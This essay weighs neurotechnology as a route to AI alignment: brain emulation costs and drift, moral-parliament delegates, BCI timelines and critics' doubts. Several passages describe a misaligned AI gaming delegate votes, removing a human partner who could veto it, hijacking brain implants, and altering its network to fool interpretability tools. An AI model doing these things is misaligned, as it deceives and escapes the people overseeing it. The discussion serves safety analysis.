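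The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains how an emulated brain might go wrong. It distinguishes the rules by which neurons fire, over milliseconds, from the rules by which their connections change, over hours and days. The firing rules seem fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for changing connections look far more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a change of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might begin as a recognisable copy and gradually become a different person, or turn out "effectively drunk or insane". A short interview would not reveal the problem, so testers would have to watch the emulation for about as long as they meant to rely on it.

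Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would have that person's values, including the selfish ones. If the person badly wants to survive, so will the emulation, and each may want the same computer time or money for itself. The memo's author also doubts that a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has ever faced, and notes that researchers can inspect language models in much more depth than emulations and have tested them far more. Turning an emulation into a superintelligence would make it even harder to trust, because this would change the mind far more than any drug does. Drift in an emulation's values is a more serious problem than inherited selfishness, since it could happen even if the original person had excellent values.

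### How far emulation research has got

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a working model that combines them. Zanichelli and colleagues report large advances in all three since 2008. Researchers have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500, for the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Microscopes can now record the activity of nearly all the neurons in a larval zebrafish, or of about a million in a mouse's cortex.

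Nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual, and they don't know which biological details a faithful brain model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but according to the memo, the most advanced model of a whole organism in 2026 is BAAIWorm, which reproduces the worm's basic movements but cannot learn and does not copy any particular worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has 86 billion neurons.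 Even for a mouse, the human labour of checking the wiring map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, according to a 2023 estimate that Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*, though AI is reducing that work quickly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

Running an emulation would be expensive too. The memo's author, who made many of the estimates with the help of the AI model Claude, calculates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $40,000 an hour. The emulation would think at most about five times as fast as a person, so the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost at least $8,000, against perhaps $200 for a skilled human worker. These figures are rough and cheaper methods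 may turn up, but they make it hard to picture large numbers of trusted emulations overseeing AI systems that run faster and cost far less.

### Partial emulations and the moral parliament

Cvitkovic's idea of training models on individual people's brain data avoids most of this expense. These partial emulations would reproduce people's value judgments without the rest of the mind. He suggests that enough of them could serve as a "moral parliament" for an advanced AI. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had used the phrase for a way of handling moral uncertainty in which imaginary delegates bargain over what to do, but their delegates represent rival ethical theories, while Cvitkovic's would represent individual people.

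Cvitkovic thinks real people would be too slow for this role. If an AI raised one question every second, it would raise 86,400 a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each and worked for eight hours would answer 2,880. Whole brain emulations would run at only a few times human speed, so they wouldn't solve the problem, and the parliament needs small, cheap models instead.

Cvitkovic thinks such models might predict each person's moral judgments with much less error than the variance in judgments between people. This is a sensible standard because, if people rate how wrong an action is, a model that predicts the average rating for every person has a mean squared error exactly equal to that variance. A model that does no better captures nothing about the individual, and a parliament of such models would be a needlessly complicated way to find the average judgment. Much lower error would preserve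 the disagreements that make a parliament worth having.

Meeting the standard would not make the parliament reliable. If 100 delegates each err by about 10 points and their errors are independent, the error in their average is about 1 point. But if all the delegates shared a base model that shifted every rating by 5 points, adding delegates would not reduce that shift.

New questions are harder. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well on familiar subjects, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like. Brain recordings would supply more information, but a partial emulation trained on them would still mostly learn which judgments go with which situations. Those patterns are least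 reliable in situations nobody has faced before, which is where an advanced AI would most need advice.

Language models may also be an easier alternative to partial emulations. The memo's author argues that these models already contain a rich model of human values, learned from everything people have written, and that researchers can interview living people without scanning their brains. A language model given a long interview with someone might predict their votes quite well. Brain data would be worth collecting only if it improved on that prediction, and experiments on moral reasoning have so far found no reliable gain from it.

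The AI might also learn to manipulate the votes. If it had access to the delegates, it could try thousands of versions of a proposal until it found one that the delegates approved but the people they model would reject. Such a parliament would still need its living members. They could not answer every question, but they could vote on a random sample, and engineers could suspend any delegate that no longer voted like the person it represented.

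## Would it arrive in time, and would it prevent misalignment?

In 2022, Cvitkovic estimated in *Cause Area* that neurotechnologies then in clinical trials could have large-scale effects in one to five decades, with a mean of 30 years (2052). He also thought that, with concerted effort, tools then in clinical or preclinical development could start to benefit AI safety in 10 to 20 years (2032 to 2042).

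### How he reached these dates

Cvitkovic looked at how long earlier devices took to come into consistent use. Surgeons first implanted prototype deep brain stimulators, which send current through electrodes far inside the brain, in the late 1960s. American regulators stopped sales in 1976 until someone produced trial data. No company would run a trial until neurologists agreed on how to measure improvement, so regulators didn't approve the devices for tremor until 1997, or for all cases of Parkinson's disease until 2002. Cvitkovic counts about 40 years from first human use to consistent use, including a pause of about 20 years to satisfy the regulator.

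Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, took about 50 years. Surgeons first tried electrodes for hearing loss in 1957. Twenty-two patients had prototypes by 1977, and regulators approved the devices for adults in 1984. Many deaf adults did not want them, and demand was stronger after regulators approved them for children in 1990.

Some products on his list moved faster. Prozac took 15 years from synthesis to approval and then spread almost at once. American surgeons first performed LASIK eye surgery in 1992 and were doing over a million a year in the following decade. BCIs have been slower. A patient controlled an artificial hand through electrodes in his cortex in 2004, and 22 years later Neuralink's implant is still experimental.

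The 30-year figure is Cvitkovic's judgment about this list, not a calculated average. He wrote that any one device might differ from it by 20 years in either direction. The list is probably a little optimistic, since it contains few inventions that never caught on.

The 10-to-20-year range covers only preclinical work through a successful demonstration in people. Cvitkovic leaves out the time adoption would take because he thinks a few users could be enough. In his example, an AI learns by imitating one person, and a better view of that person's moral judgments might change how a takeoff turns out.

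This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that healthy people will choose to have brain surgery. But a demonstration only shows that a device works. Researchers would then have to use it to record moral judgments, learn to decode them and persuade an AI developer to use the results. The forecast also depends on a concerted effort, and Cvitkovic found almost nobody making one in 2022. If the effort began in 2027, the same reasoning would give a forecast of 2037 to 2047.

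### Set against AI progress

In the Protocol Labs talk, Cvitkovic conceded that he expected no effect on AI for five years, a period that ends in late 2027. AI has already advanced a long way. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

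AI systems are also getting better at AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. The experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months.

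When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and they chose problems with quick, clear results, which may make AI systems look more capable than they are. But even the original median falls before 2032, the earliest date in Cvitkovic's range.

Half the probability in a forecast of when AI will arrive falls after the median date, and neurotechnology might still help if AI takes longer than expected. Developing neurotechnology for that possibility is easier to defend than claiming that it will probably be ready in time.

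### A former researcher's doubts

The most discouraging comment under *Cause Area* came from someone who had started a career in BCIs almost 15 years earlier and left for investing after realising "how stuck it was". They were interested in devices for healthy people and thought the field was at a complete standstill.

Devices outside the head are limited because the tissue and bone around the brain act as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes in a signal through and removes fast ones. Electrodes under the skull avoid this filter, but the commenter did not expect anyone to have them implanted for recreation. Electrodes inside the brain also provoke scarring. The device then needs a stronger signal to get through the scar, and the stronger signal causes more scarring. Drugs that suppress the immune system can prevent this, but few healthy people would take them just to use a gadget.

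Cvitkovic replied that three newer approaches seemed to avoid these barriers: minimally invasive ultrasound, implants placed in blood vessels, and cell therapies that make neurons respond to light. He said none had existed 15 years earlier. He agreed that BCIs would spread slowly outside medicine, but repeated that they did not have to spread quickly to matter for AI safety.

His reply answers the claim that nothing has changed. It also makes the commenter's point about recreation less important, since an alignment project could work with a few dozen volunteers, including patients who already have implants for medical reasons. But the commenter also said the field was moving far more slowly than AI, and Cvitkovic's examples are less reassuring on that point. Synchron, which puts electrodes in a blood vessel, started in 2012, published results in sheep in 2016 and received American permission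 for a human trial in 2021. That is quick for a brain implant, but it still took nine years.

### How long would it take to record a whole brain?

Some of the more ambitious plans need recordings from a very large number of single neurons. In the online discussion of the January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment, one of the people who wrote up the event estimated how long this might take. The estimate used a study by Stevenson and Kording, which found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled roughly every 7.4 years over about 60 years.

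The calculation starts with 10,000 neurons in 2023, which the commenter considered optimistic, and ends with a human brain of about 100 billion:

log₂(100,000,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 23.3 doublings

23.3 × 7.4 years ≈ 172 years

On this trend, scientists would record every neuron in a human brain in about 2195. The commenter gave the date as 2104, when the trend would have reached only about 20 million neurons. The mistake seems to come from the commenter's expectation that scientists would record a whole mouse brain, with 100 million neurons, by 2030. Going from 10,000 neurons to 100 million takes 13.3 doublings, or 98 years. A human brain has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, which adds another 74 years. Adding those 74 years to 2030 gives 2104.

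If faster methods doubled the number every two years, scientists would reach 100 billion much sooner, in about 2070. To get there by 2042, the end of Cvitkovic's range, they would have to double it every ten months.

Electrodes can't follow the trend to the end, because they destroy tissue. The commenter estimated that a Utah array, a common research implant, kills about 200 neurons for each one it records. A thinner probe, Neuropixels, kills about 2.5. Even at that lower rate, recording 29% of the brain's neurons would kill the rest.

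This is a serious problem for whole brain emulation and for the closest kinds of merging. It matters less for Cvitkovic's main proposal, because a device might detect a moral judgment from the combined activity of many neurons. Ultrasound, the method he favours, can image details about a tenth of a millimetre across without placing anything in brain tissue, but nobody knows whether that is fine enough. The workshop's participants judged that the technologies most likely to help alignment were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop.

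### How long could enhanced people keep up?

*We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, argues that people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent. Its author guessed that this would take about 15 years and that people would keep control of AI for about six. By those guesses, people would lose control around 2029 and become superintelligent around 2038. The author concluded that more people should work on BCIs and hoped that AI might speed up the research.

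One commenter thought the chance of an upgrade in about 15 years was essentially zero, because even a prototype that reliably made chimpanzees much cleverer would need about that long for adaptation, ethical review and human testing. Another had started a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, but left it and eventually moved to AI safety. This commenter had come to expect human-level AI in one to five years and substantial enhancement in 50 to 75, and thought an extra year of effort would do more to delay dangerous AI than to bring enhancement closer.

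Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, doubted that an upgrade would help for long even if it arrived in time. He thought the proposed enhancements would let people keep up with human-level AI for no more than "a few weeks or months", because AI systems would keep improving AI and a person joined to one would soon contribute almost nothing. In his view, the benefit would have to come from better decisions at the start, such as aligning the first very capable systems.

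niplav makes the same argument with numbers. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. The results from Jaffe and Sherburn give a rough idea of how soon that could be. By computing time, the leading models have been doubling their performance every three months. By the quality of their final results, they have taken about 15 months. Neither figure measures how hard an AI is to supervise, but both suggest that a twofold improvement in people would not last long.

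Shulman also doubted that BCIs would improve adult intelligence much, because many differences in people's abilities arise while the brain is first developing. Genetic changes could act earlier, but would take decades to have an effect. He was more hopeful that BCIs could help people prove their honesty. American and Chinese leaders, for example, might use one to show each other that they meant to keep a treaty on AI. This is close to Cvitkovic's idea for lie detection. A single well-timed use could matter even if no enhanced person ever kept pace with an AI.

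### A company that changed its plans

The software consultancy AE Studio is useful evidence because it had already committed money to BCIs. From 2016 it planned to use its profits to develop them, partly in the hope of making people intelligent and wise enough to solve alignment. In December 2023, with about 150 staff, it announced that it would expand its work on technical alignment instead, citing shortening AI timelines.

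The company didn't give up on the idea altogether. Its list of ten neglected approaches includes mapping human values with BCIs and training AI on brain signals. The company also suggests using advanced AI to speed up BCI research, then using the resulting devices to enhance alignment researchers, which it speculates might be safer than having AI do the alignment research.

If AI sped up neurotechnology, the history of deep brain stimulation would be a poor guide to the future. AI could shorten the design of a device and the analysis of its data, but surgeons would still have to operate, and patients would still have to live with the implant long enough for any harm to show. An AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years might also already be dangerous, and people would have to trust it before the devices meant to make it trustworthy were ready.

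AE Studio's decision also weakens one of Cvitkovic's arguments for funding neurotechnology, that it takes little talent from AI safety. The company moved into alignment because it thought its experience with brain data and machine learning would be useful there. A surgeon's or implant materials expert's experience may not be, but the company's move suggests that the two fields compete for some of the same people.

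### Would better tools make an AI behave differently?

Even if the tools were ready tomorrow, they might not solve the main problem. A commenter in the discussion *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* rejected the premise that alignment is hard because AI would struggle to understand human values. An AI can know what people want and still pursue something else, as a con artist does with a victim. Brain data could improve the AI's knowledge, but developers would still need a way to train it to act on that knowledge.

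niplav has a similar objection to merging. Almost anything a person could do to an AI through a BCI, such as rating its choices or inspecting its network, they could also do at a keyboard. The implant makes the interaction faster, but if none of those activities makes an AI safe, doing them faster won't help much.

Merging could also give a misaligned AI a reason to get rid of its human partner. If the person can change the AI's goals or block its actions, the AI will achieve its current goals more fully without that person. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, or if it isn't trying to maximise anything. This argument applies most strongly to an AI that pursues one goal without limit. It applies less to systems with weaker or more mixed aims, though they too might treat a person's veto as an obstacle to finishing a task.

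niplav did find some possible uses that go beyond speed. Engineers could give long-term planning to people with BCIs and leave only short tasks to the AI, so that the part most likely to form dangerous plans would be human. A person might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when something is wrong. Both depend on the AI thinking slowly enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to take part.

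### A way into the brain

A device that writes to the brain could give a hostile AI direct influence over its user. *Cause Area* gives the example of an implant that prevents impulsive behaviour. An AI that took control of such implants could make government officials more reckless or vengeful and so escalate a conflict. niplav thinks people may have little defence against this. They have long experience of others trying to manipulate them in conversation, but the brain did not evolve to resist an attack on its neurons.

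AI systems are already good at breaking into computers. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that the two OpenAI models solved its hardest simulated attack. The target was a company network whose designers had reviewed its security and planted no weaknesses. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards for the test. An implant is a different target, but anyone who connects one to an AI should assume that the AI may be able to attack its software.

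Cvitkovic recognised that even a device that only reads brain activity could show a hostile AI whether its attempts at persuasion were working. He added that an AI clever enough to exploit this might not need a brain sensor to do terrible harm. niplav describes a risk that doesn't require an implant. An AI that knows which tools researchers use to inspect it could alter its network so that those tools display something manipulative, such as signs that it is suffering in confinement.

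### Changing the values an AI is supposed to learn

Cvitkovic worries most about value shift, which is hard to judge afterwards. He asks how the law should treat someone whose values change in a way they would have rejected beforehand but now want to keep. Asking the person whether they are happy with the change doesn't settle the matter, because they would judge it by their new values.

This complicates a plan to align AI with values read from the brain, because if people's devices have already shifted those values, the AI will learn the shifted ones. The AI might also have a reason to change people's values itself, just as it might tamper with a reading of wellbeing. Designers could have the AI follow values recorded before anyone used the device, but then it would also ignore people who had since changed their minds through experience and argument.

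### Helping to build more powerful AI

Better knowledge of the brain could also speed up AI. Some early ideas in deep learning came from models of neurons. Cvitkovic admits that nobody could be confident beforehand that new findings would help safety more than capability. Shulman thought that understanding pieces of the brain, such as the algorithms of its cortical columns, could let people build human-level AI before they could emulate a particular person's brain.

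*How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) discusses what Bain and McCay call the "neural democratisation of AI". Better brain models might let engineers build AI that learns from less data and uses less energy. More companies and countries could then afford to develop frontier systems, and regulators would have more systems to watch. The paper leaves open whether brain-inspired AI might also be safer.

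The slow pace of neurotechnology reduces this danger as well as the benefit. If useful brain data arrives only in the late 2030s, it may come too late to speed up the first superintelligent systems. The worst case is that neuroscience produces a few general ideas about learning early, which could make AI more capable long before anyone understood how the brain forms moral judgments.

### Does human judgment still add anything?

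If Shulman is right that the benefit has to come from good early decisions, it matters whether people still make any of those decisions better than AI does. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* for one kind of decision, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. They asked experienced researchers to score proposals written by an AI, then kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. The best model, Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with the preference 77% of the time.

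Guessing would score about 50%, and with so few pairs each model's result is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had used little computation and could not search the web. The reader doubted that either had given a considered opinion.

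*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025 and compared them with human papers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the widest gap in expected success. The models usually identified the topics that researchers went on to study but rarely the specific approaches.

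These results fit with TasteVal, where models did better than experts on problems that gave quick, clear feedback. People seem to keep an advantage when nobody can check the answer soon, as with many alignment decisions. This supports Cvitkovic's hope that improving human judgment could be worthwhile, at least for now.

But the improvement need not come from a device. Baig and colleagues had their researchers score the proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Agreement between researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for the revised judgments they felt strongly confident about. Some of that gain came from leaving out the less confident judgments, and some came from simple corrections, as when one researcher had misread a proposal. Anyone proposing a brain implant to improve such decisions would need to show that it helped more than discussion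 does.
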